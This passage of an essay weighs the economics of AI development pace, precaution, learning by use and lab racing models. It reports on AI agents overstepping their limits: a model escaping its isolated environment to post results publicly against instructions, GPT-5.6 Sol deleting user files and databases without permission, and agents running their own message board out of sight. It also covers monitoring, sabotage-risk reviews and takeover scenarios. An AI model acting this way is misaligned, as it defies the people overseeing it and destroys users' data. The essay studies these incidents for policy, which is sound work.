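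Even if the best pace is above zero, it may be slower than today's. Suppose state risk is 0.1% a year, and transition risk is also 0.1% a year at today's pace but rises with the square of the pace, so that doubling the pace quadruples it. For progress that would take a century at today's pace, cumulative risk is 0.20. Doubling or halving the pace raises it to 0.25, so today's pace is best. If transition risk at today's pace were 0.4% a year instead, the best pace would be half of today's.

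Nobody has measured how much of AI risk is state risk and how much is transition risk. Gan notes that a model in use poses state risk, because it has more chances to do harm the longer it runs, while training a stronger model poses transition risk. A pause in training removes the transition risk for as long as it lasts, but the state risk from models already in use continues.

The risk a pause adds depends heavily on its length. At the simulation's 0.1% a year, holding technology still for two years adds only about 0.2 percentage points to cumulative risk, so such a pause would be worth having if it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than that. The pause would add more risk if the AI systems already in use were themselves a serious danger, or if it delayed something that would soon make the world much safer. But the argument that permanent stagnation is fatal gives very little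 reason to reject the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

### How large a gamble is worth taking

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his example, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of ending the world each year. When *γ* = 1, people are willing to run this risk for about 40 years. They would take "a one-in-three chance of killing everyone" in return for a 50-fold gain, he told Stanford's business school.

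Jones (2025) reported in a set of slides that the acceptable risk falls to about 2% when *γ* rises to 2 or 3. It falls because welfare has a ceiling. Suppose that people rate their present lives at 98 out of 100, with death at 0. Even unlimited wealth could add only 2 points, so they should refuse any gamble with more than a 2% chance of death. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, Jones also found that people might accept more risk if AI could help them live longer, because they would then be risking years of life to gain more years of life.

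Jones's model and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assume the same preferences, though their results seem to clash. When *γ* is above 1, people gain little from more consumption, so they will give up a lot of it for safety and will also refuse to bet their lives on getting richer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, these preferences save civilisation, whereas in Jones's they lead people to turn AI down. The results differ because Jones treats a world without AI as safe. Choosing between the models therefore requires knowing how dangerous the world would be without AI, and whether AI would make it less so.

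*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner (2025), applies Jones's question to an AI that takes over the world's important decisions. "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something as bad. In their breakdown, this happens if an AI arrives that can do every economically valuable job better than people, it takes over, and its goals either conflict with human welfare from the start or later go wrong and nobody can correct them. If each of these four events has a 50% chance once it becomes possible, p(doom) is 19%.

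They then calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction that a planner acting for all humanity would accept. The table assumes that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and that the planner discounts the future by 3% a year.

| *γ* | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's preferred value of 1.5, the planner would reject even a 1% risk. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would accept AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover.

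Growiec and Prettner leave out dangers unrelated to AI, and say that adding a small constant one would not change their results much. This is true because they measure welfare discounted at 3% a year. At that rate, a loss a century away counts about 5% as much as a loss today, so state risk that builds up over centuries hardly matters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether humanity ever suffers a catastrophe, so risk in distant centuries matters a great deal to their answer. Someone who mainly cares about people alive today should give more weight to Growiec and Prettner's result, which favours caution.

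In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts his estimate from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP annually. His full model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers, even if it gives no weight to the welfare of future generations.

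One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. Philanthropic funders of AI safety expect to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, less than a hundredth of that. Including the labs' safety work would narrow the gap only slightly, unless that work is far larger than their headcounts suggest. Jones's figures depend on the money being effective, and the field, which has too few people to spend its present budget, could not use $300 billion soon.

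### A society that has to react

This gap is a problem for Trammell and Aschenbrenner because the planner in their model always spends the right amount. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that real policy on existential risk is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that a slowdown would reduce cumulative risk only if policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They don't estimate how severe or lasting it would have to be. Their fixed-schedule example shows that policy can fail this way even if safety measures improve forever, because those measures can still fall behind.

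Supporters of acceleration tend to skip this condition. *Faster, Please!*, a newsletter in favour of faster progress, concluded from the paper that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, because growth reduces risk in their model largely by bringing about strict regulation sooner. They add that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* might be read as saying that *x* should never be far below 1, and that nothing in their paper supports this.

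The model therefore supports acceleration but not complacency, though they do not put it this way. In the model, growth makes people safer because a planner notices the danger and gives up consumption to reduce it. Real societies have no such planner and notice dangers through scientists, accidents, journalists and worried voters. Public alarm can be mistaken and can lead to useless sacrifices. But a country that sped up AI and taught its citizens to dismiss every warning would lose the response that makes speed safe in the model. Huang's wish that labs would eventually spend 80% of their effort on safety fits the model well, but his complaint about frightening messages fits only where those messages are wrong or discourage spending on safety.

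Unlike a single planner, competing companies and countries each bear only part of the harm they risk, so they may choose speed even when all of them would prefer more safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that giving every firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner but can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on the size of the market.

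The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether the danger will ever pass. Many writers describe the present as a "time of perils" that humanity must get through to reach safety, but Thorstad argued that they had mostly asserted this without defending it. He also criticised an early draft of Aschenbrenner's model, in which risk came from how much people consumed rather than from what they knew how to build. In the current version, technology raises the hazard rate directly, which addresses that criticism. The model gives a reason to expect the danger to fall, but it relies on a theory about how people behave as they get richer, and nobody has seen a society rich enough to test it.

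Growth may also stop. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that progress must level off eventually, so faster progress today mostly changes when humanity reaches the plateau. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a plateau makes eventual catastrophe certain, because a planner who stops getting richer also stops making larger sacrifices for safety, and the hazard rate settles above zero. Even endless growth may be too slow. With the simulation's values, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for long-term survival to be possible. In either case, humanity would need some other route to permanent safety, such as a defence that makes engineered viruses harmless, and the pace of growth would matter mainly by affecting how soon people found it.

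A related doubt is whether people still near the bottom of the curve should climb it at all. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online post, suggests that the argument for faster growth probably fails if the risk at the peak is high enough. Suppose that staying put carries a 0.01% risk of catastrophe a year, while crossing the peak carries a 2% risk a year for 50 years. Waiting for 1,000 years would then carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, and crossing a 63% chance. Waiting forever would still end in catastrophe, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner's theorem holds, but few people would choose to cross unless they could not stay where they were.

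AI may also take the choice of *x* away from people. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that runs the economy and causes growing side effects, such as pollution or the spread of lethal weapons. If people can still correct its goals, they expect it to give up some growth for safety, as a human planner would. If its goals are fixed before anyone recognises the danger, it keeps growing the economy and spends nothing on protection, and the extra wealth raises the hazard rate until humanity dies out.

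## Learning safety through use or before use

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model always knows how dangerous a technology is. Real societies have to find out, either by testing it before people use it or by watching what happens when they do. If most hazards are discovered and fixed through use, people who are too frightened to use AI will also be slow to make it safe. This may be a better argument for Huang's view than the one about investment, because it holds even if safety budgets never fall.

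### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The classic statement of this view is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. He contrasted two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting harm and preventing it, for example by keeping a drug off the market until trials show it is safe. Resilience means coping with harm once it appears and learning from it. A drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for new diseases makes a society more resilient.

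Wildavsky thought modern societies relied too much on anticipation. People can imagine far more dangers than will ever materialise, and every wrong guess uses up money and attention they could have spent on the real ones. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he argued that anticipation is the better strategy only if people know what will go wrong, when, how and how badly, and then act on that knowledge. But he accepted that societies should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale.

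Trial and error also makes people richer, and Wildavsky held that "richer is safer". Wealth pays for hospitals, spare capacity and skilled people, which help against dangers nobody foresaw. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his book, describes his comparison of two earthquakes of similar strength. The 1971 earthquake in Los Angeles killed few people, while one a year later in Managua, in much poorer Nicaragua, killed thousands. In an article for Econlib, Wildavsky and Adam Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

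These examples only partly favor wealth and trial and error over anticipation. Part of the link between income and health exists because healthy people can earn more. California had also been tightening its building codes since an earthquake in 1933. Those codes are a form of anticipation, though engineers based them on experience of earlier disasters. Wealth and trial and error helped Los Angeles partly by helping it anticipate the next earthquake.

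### The precautionary principle

Wildavsky mainly criticized the precautionary principle, which has many versions. The weak version allows regulation without conclusive evidence of harm. The strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk, so a company would have to show its product is safe before selling it.

Critics of the precautionary principle often attack the strong version but quote the weak one. The Econlib article says the principle tells people not to weigh a regulation's health benefits against its costs. But the 2003 San Francisco law it quotes says only that a lack of "full scientific certainty" is not enough reason to postpone protective measures. A city can follow this weak version and still compare costs and benefits.

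The best-known objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that every option carries risks, so a principle that forbids taking risks forbids everything. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he included doing nothing among the things it would forbid. If the principle forbids a government to approve a medical AI system until somebody proves it harmless, it also forbids leaving patients with doctors who make mistakes that the system would have caught. People avoid this contradiction only by ignoring some of the risks, and fear influences which ones they ignore.

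Sunstein still saw a place for caution. He proposed paying close attention to costs and benefits and reserving a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks. Huang and Amodei disagree about whether AI poses such a risk, so his argument does little to settle their dispute.

### How often precaution turns out to be a false alarm

Fear does a lot of harm if it often leads regulators to restrict harmless things. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, examined the scientific evidence on 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

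Only four of the 88 cases qualified. About a third turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the others were alarms that never led to regulation, or cases where the critics had considered only one of several dangers.

Hansen and Tickner's count can't support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The 88 cases are complaints by critics, most of them from a handful of books, rather than a sample of all precautionary rules, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which precaution fails. The strict definition also keeps the number low. It excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which led British parents to refuse a safe vaccine, because no government restricted the vaccine. A ban can also prevent the research that would show it was unnecessary, because researchers can't study the effects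 of a product that nobody uses.

Only two of the four confirmed cases resemble the excessive caution that some people fear over AI, in which governments hold a technology back. These are a warning label on the sweetener saccharin and the slow approval of food irradiation, which kills germs. In the other two cases, the government did too much of something. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. Some people died as a result of the campaign. In 1971, officials had farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

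Bacon preservatives, one of the rejected cases, may be a better guide. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, can form chemicals that cause cancer. A ban would have raised the risk of botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. US regulators instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the chemicals. As with CT scanners, alarm led to a safer product that people kept using.

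### When waiting is worth it

Two economic models show what the choice between testing and use depends on. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability *μ*, the new technology has harmful uses that will eventually cause a disaster, which arrives at a rate of *λ* a year. When the disaster arrives, each industry already using the technology has a probability *η* of being unable to switch back. The paper gives the example of schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

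An industry should switch when

gain from switching now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

where *L* is the lasting loss to an industry that cannot go back. Waiting helps because every year without a disaster makes one less likely. In their example, *μ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 5% a year, so *μ* falls to 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40.

Suppose the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, *η* is 50%, and people discount the future by 4% a year. By year 20, the new technology produces about 12.7% more than the old. The chance of a disaster that traps a particular industry is 0.084 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.21% a year. If the damage in that industry would cancel out everything the new technology produces, *L* equals 50 years of the old technology's output. The expected loss is then 10.5% of a year's output, which is less than the 12.7% gain, so the industry should switch. If the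 damage would be five times the new technology's output, *L* equals 372 years and the expected loss is 78%, so the industry should wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman spread industries evenly between those two levels of damage. Their formula then gives the share that should be using the new technology:

| Years since the technology appeared | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
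|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

After the early years, a more promising technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and if it will be extremely valuable for centuries, delaying it by a few years loses little of that value. This holds only if the damage would exceed the benefits; otherwise, faster improvement is a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

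Without regulation, companies switch too early because they count only the part of *L* that falls on them. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing risky uses, or letting low-risk industries adopt the technology freely while barring the most dangerous uses until people know more.

The decades in the table depend on guesses, especially that a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, so they are not a forecast for AI. If a disaster would normally appear within two years, the formula predicts that 32% of industries would switch to the slower-improving technology by year 10, instead of none. The case for a long wait is therefore weakest for dangers that appear quickly.

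### When waiting teaches nothing

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that people learn through use. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a hidden harm in the first equals the share of possible uses that people adopt, so people learn nothing if nobody uses AI.

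Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 4 if it is harmful. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If there is a 30% chance that AI is harmful, adopting it everywhere loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4). But adoption also reveals whether AI is harmful, so people keep it in the second period only if it is safe. The second period is therefore worth 0.63 on average (0.9 × 0.7), which makes the total expected gain 0.43. In this example, society should try AI even though it expects to lose at first, provided it can stop.

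If people can't stop, the best plan changes. The table gives the share of possible uses to adopt in the first period:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures follow from Gans's payoffs, although some cut-offs printed in his January 2024 draft do not match them. When adoption is irreversible, the possibility of learning makes an optimist more cautious and can make a mild pessimist bolder, and both end up running a partial trial. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly recommends small experiments instead of a pause.

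Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond to the product. A test can show whether a chatbot answers homework questions correctly, but not whether a generation of students will stop doing homework.

So learning by use works best when people can undo the harm, see it early, and survive it. The two models deal with the first two conditions but not properly with the third, because in both of them someone survives the disaster to learn from it. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* argues that a strategy of resilience is less suited to superintelligent AI than it was to the plague in medieval Venice. Venice lost much of its population but survived to improve its defences.

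### Huang's comparison with cars

Huang's claim that cars became safer as they advanced can be checked against a century of US road death records. In 1921, about 24 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove. By 1966 the figure was 5.5, and by 2024 it was about 1.2.

The fall in the death rate before 1966 supports Huang, since it came before any national safety standards for cars. Better brakes, tyres and roads, along with more experienced drivers, cut the rate by more than three quarters. But this was an improvement in unit safety, and people drove so much more that annual deaths rose from about 13,000 to about 51,000.

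Progress had also stalled by the 1960s. The death rate rose from about 5.1 in 1960 to 5.5 in 1966, although engineers already knew ways to protect people in a crash, such as the modern three-point seat belt, which Volvo had introduced in 1959. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety in favour of style and cost. General Motors had private detectives investigate him, and the scandal brought his cause far more attention. In 1966 Congress passed a law that let the government set safety standards for new cars.

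The regulator that grew out of that law later estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Some of these technologies would have spread without the law, and seat belts saved far more people once states required drivers to wear them. Safer roads, better emergency care and campaigns against drunk driving also helped, so Nader and Congress were not responsible for the whole decline since 1966.

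Cars did get safer as they advanced, but partly because of public alarm. Experience and alarm seem to have played different roles. Driving revealed what killed people and engineers found remedies, but carmakers were slow to install them until customers and politicians became angry.

### Self-driving cars before they are perfect

Self-driving cars raise the same question. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared releasing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over about 30 years.

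Little of that benefit comes from the first cars. If cars that are 10% safer did a tenth of all driving, they would prevent only about 400 of roughly 40,000 deaths a year. Gains as large as those Kalra and Groves describe require the cars to keep improving and spread widely. A terrible early crash could prevent both. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned the company, gave up on robotaxis the following year.

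Waymo, which Alphabet owns, has a much better record. It reported that in 96 million driverless miles up to June 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo did the analysis and chose the comparison itself, but a difference that large is hard to explain away. The figures are weaker evidence about deaths alone, because at the national rate human drivers would have caused only about one death over that distance. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate than the national average, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death.

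Even so, robotaxis meet all three conditions for learning by use. A crash is obvious at once and harms few people, and although deaths can't be undone, the operator can correct the software in every car or take the fleet off the road. Waymo also tested its cars extensively with human safety drivers before removing the drivers, so its record is much clearer evidence for gradual release than for speed.

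### What testing missed at OpenAI

OpenAI offers a clear example of learning by use in AI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had gone through OpenAI's usual tests, but once a limited group of staff began using it, it misbehaved in ways those tests had not covered. It kept trying when it met a restriction, where earlier models tended to give up. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment to post results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them only on an internal channel.

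OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something forbidden. When it replayed earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before publication.

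This is close to what Gans recommends. The first users were few, OpenAI watched them closely, and it could withdraw the model. OpenAI learned all this without releasing a product, so companies have an option between laboratory tests and selling to the public. But some effects were permanent even at this small scale, because other people had seen the technique that the model posted and used it in their own work before OpenAI took the post down.

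Releasing a model more widely teaches developers more about its failures, but it also exposes more people to harm. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports that after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the model deleted users' files and entire databases without permission. OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand, so use may have revealed how often the problem occurred, but not the danger itself, and customers with no backups lost their data.

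### Who gets to see the failures

Others can't learn from an error that a company keeps to itself. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach the day after it discovered what had happened. But the public learned from an outside report that OpenAI's agents had been running their own message board on a German wiki, as Fortune (2026) described in September. OpenAI treated this incident as routine, considering it another instance of misbehaviour that it had already documented. It admitted in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and said that its own disclosures needed to expand.

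OpenAI promised a reporting framework and began to publish more. By Fortune's count, it had described 19 cases by 16 October. Most were from May or June, so other developers waited months for lessons they could have used immediately. Crash investigators have a much easier job because car crashes are hard to hide.

The evaluation organisation METR had the same difficulty when it compiled examples of AI agents misbehaving. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 examples from public documents, most of them probably from real use, and two that companies shared anonymously. Of the 24 public examples, Anthropic had published 21 and OpenAI three. Anthropic's larger number may mean only that it reports more. If the public treats every disclosure as a scandal, companies have a reason to report less. Fear can therefore make it harder to learn from incidents, unless governments require all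 companies to report them.

Failures may also become harder to see before they cause harm. AI models often reason in ordinary language before they act, which lets people check for bad intentions. But according to Fortune, OpenAI found that the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

METR has also examined how well a company can establish in advance that its models are safe. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, with access to an unredacted version. On 20 October it published a review of a later Anthropic report, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to safeguards or training,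 and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would expect. For now, models' limited capabilities keep their mistakes small enough to learn from. Each more capable model weakens that protection, and neither Anthropic's tests nor its monitoring is good enough yet to replace it.

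## Rivalry and what a slowdown buys

The faster labs improve AI models, the sooner the models become powerful enough that people might not survive their mistakes. Fear of AI risk can slow labs down, but it can also speed them up, because people who expect somebody to build dangerous AI anyway may decide that careful people should build it first.

### Labs founded out of fear

Some founders of today's leading labs reasoned this way, though the evidence varies and is weakest for DeepMind, which started in 2010. Shane Legg, one of its founders, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. But his co-founder Demis Hassabis has mostly described the company's purpose as scientific. DeepMind therefore shows that people who fear AI will still build it, but it doesn't show that fear was their reason.

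OpenAI is a clearer case. In May 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel similarly writes that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* alarmed Musk, who then turned to building a superintelligent AI himself. Goertzel is summarising as an outsider, so Altman's email is better evidence.

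Anthropic grew out of a dispute inside OpenAI. Alexander, drawing on *The New Yorker*, writes that in 2017 Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Fear of AI risk therefore led to a plan for cooperation and, after that plan failed, helped create another competitor.

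It is hard to establish whether these labs made AI arrive sooner, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Google was investing heavily in AI before OpenAI existed. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 led Google's managers to declare a "code red" and rush out their own products, so OpenAI very likely had some effect on the pace.

Amodei says Anthropic's purpose was to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist, but he concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices, and that its own practices are still far from adequate. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic lowers the risk when rivals copy its safety practices, or how much it raises the risk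 by speeding up the field. Suppose the risk would have been 20% without Anthropic, and the copying cut it to 16%. If the speedup then added 3 percentage points, Anthropic would still have made the world safer, but if it added 5, the company would have made the world more dangerous.

Governments also hurry because they fear losing to rivals. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on how governments might respond to advanced AI, mentions both the US AI Action Plan's promise to win the race and calls for an American Manhattan Project, but questions how far this thinking has spread in Washington. The original Manhattan Project shows how such a fear can outlast its cause. The physicists who urged the United States to study atomic weapons in 1939 feared that Germany would build them. Germany had given up any serious attempt by 1942. Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this in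 late 1944, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

### A race between two labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this kind of rivalry. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*, and otherwise it works.

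A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leading lab has a capability of 1.3 and the follower 0.9, and both know it. If *e* = 1, the follower has nothing to lose and will drop every precaution for a chance of winning, which gives it a score of 0.9. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety to 0.4, so it wins but runs a 60% chance of disaster.

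If *e* = 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.4, which would make its chance of success less than 40%. Letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, to the follower, so it gains nothing by trying to overtake. The chance of disaster is then 20%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead is dangerous. If the lead were 0.1 instead of 0.4 and *e* were 1, the chance of disaster would be 90%.

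Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team's capability is random. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
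| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Having more teams makes a close race more likely, so it usually raises the risk. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports the same finding from the newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues.

Knowing more about rivals also makes the race more dangerous here. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while two teams that know nothing have little reason to, because a small cut will probably not change who wins. But *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that information can either increase or reduce the danger, since rivals may also discover that they are far apart and relax. AI labs know a good deal about one another because they sell their models to the public, so they are closest to the last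 column.

The model also applies to fear, because *e* compares how bad losing the race would be for a lab with how bad a disaster would be. If losing would be half as bad, *e* is 0.5, and the average risk with two labs that know each other's capabilities is 23%. If both labs come to fear a disaster twice as much, *e* falls to 0.25 and the risk to 12%. If they instead come to fear losing twice as much, *e* rises to 1 and the risk to 42%. A warning that AI is immensely powerful may well increase both fears, and if both double, the risk stays at 23%.

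All this rests on the assumption that making AI safer slows its development, which Huang denies. The assumption is most plausible for precautions that customers won't pay for, such as guarding against a danger that only a later model will pose.

### When safety research buys speed

Huang assumes that better safety methods make AI safer. In a race, labs may instead use part of the improvement to develop AI faster, much as some drivers speed up when they have better brakes.

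Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* starts with a case in which a safety breakthrough reaches every company, yet several years later the AI systems they release are as risky as before. The app lets users explore a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three colleagues. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a similar set-up, in which competitors divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of disaster, and performance, which determines how they rank against one another. When safety becomes cheaper, each competitor can move money into performance. If they all do so, nobody gets ahead and everyone loses some of the extra safety.

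Armstrong and colleagues did not study this problem, but their model can show when it arises. Take the two labs with a gap of 0.4 again, and suppose that a new method halves the danger from any given amount of corner-cutting:

| | Risk before the new method | Risk if nobody changes behaviour | Risk once both labs respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals (*e* = 1) | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Milder rivals (*e* = 0.5) | 20% | 10% | 30% |

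Among bitter rivals, the method works as intended, because the follower had already dropped every precaution it could. Milder rivals end up worse off. Before the method, the follower stayed out of the race because overtaking the leader meant accepting a risk of more than 60%. The method lowers that risk to about 30%, so the follower speeds up. The leader then has to cut its own safety to stay in front, and this continues until the follower has no precautions left to drop.

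Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, describe similar restraint between countries. When rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging country is not very capable, the lagging country does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If it holds back partly because of the risk to itself, making the technology somewhat safer could weaken its restraint.

How far developers use a safety improvement to go faster probably also depends on how much a small lead helps them win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when a slight advantage makes victory much more likely. So the same research grant could do a lot of good in a market where several companies can prosper, but much less in a contest that each side thinks only one can win.

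### Whether a pause would backfire

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of technology, published an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. No major lab paused. Later that year, Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that such a pause would make AI more dangerous.

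One of her reasons was that chips would keep improving during a pause, so labs would jump ahead when it ended. Suppose the computing power available to a lab doubles every year. After a two-year pause, its next model could use four times as much as its last one. But the lab would have reached that level by the same date without the pause, so the extra computing power can cancel the delay but can't make the more powerful model arrive earlier. The real loss is that nobody would have used the model in between and learned from its failures. A pause might also reduce orders for new chips, though labs would still want some to run their existing models.

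Belrose also thought that safety researchers need real models to test their ideas on, and that a pause would push them back towards theory. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, as Amodei's argument about timing implies. Researchers could spend a long time studying today's models, although they could still miss problems that appear only in stronger ones.

Her remaining worry was that development would move to companies and countries that care less about safety. In a statement quoted in a commentary on Amodei's September essay, Anthropic made much the same point, saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting a wider public debate. The usual reply is to include the rivals in the pause. Whether that is possible depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

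Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds several dangers of campaigning for a pause, even if no pause happens. If people warn of disaster and none comes, the public may ignore later warnings. Governments may conclude that AI matters so much that they have to win. AI companies may unite in their own defense and push out their safety researchers. But Bostrom thinks a failed campaign could also raise money for safety work, because funders and politicians may see that work as an acceptable alternative to stopping.

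### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom mainly asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. He compares them to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. The patient could wait for a better surgeon but might die in the meantime.

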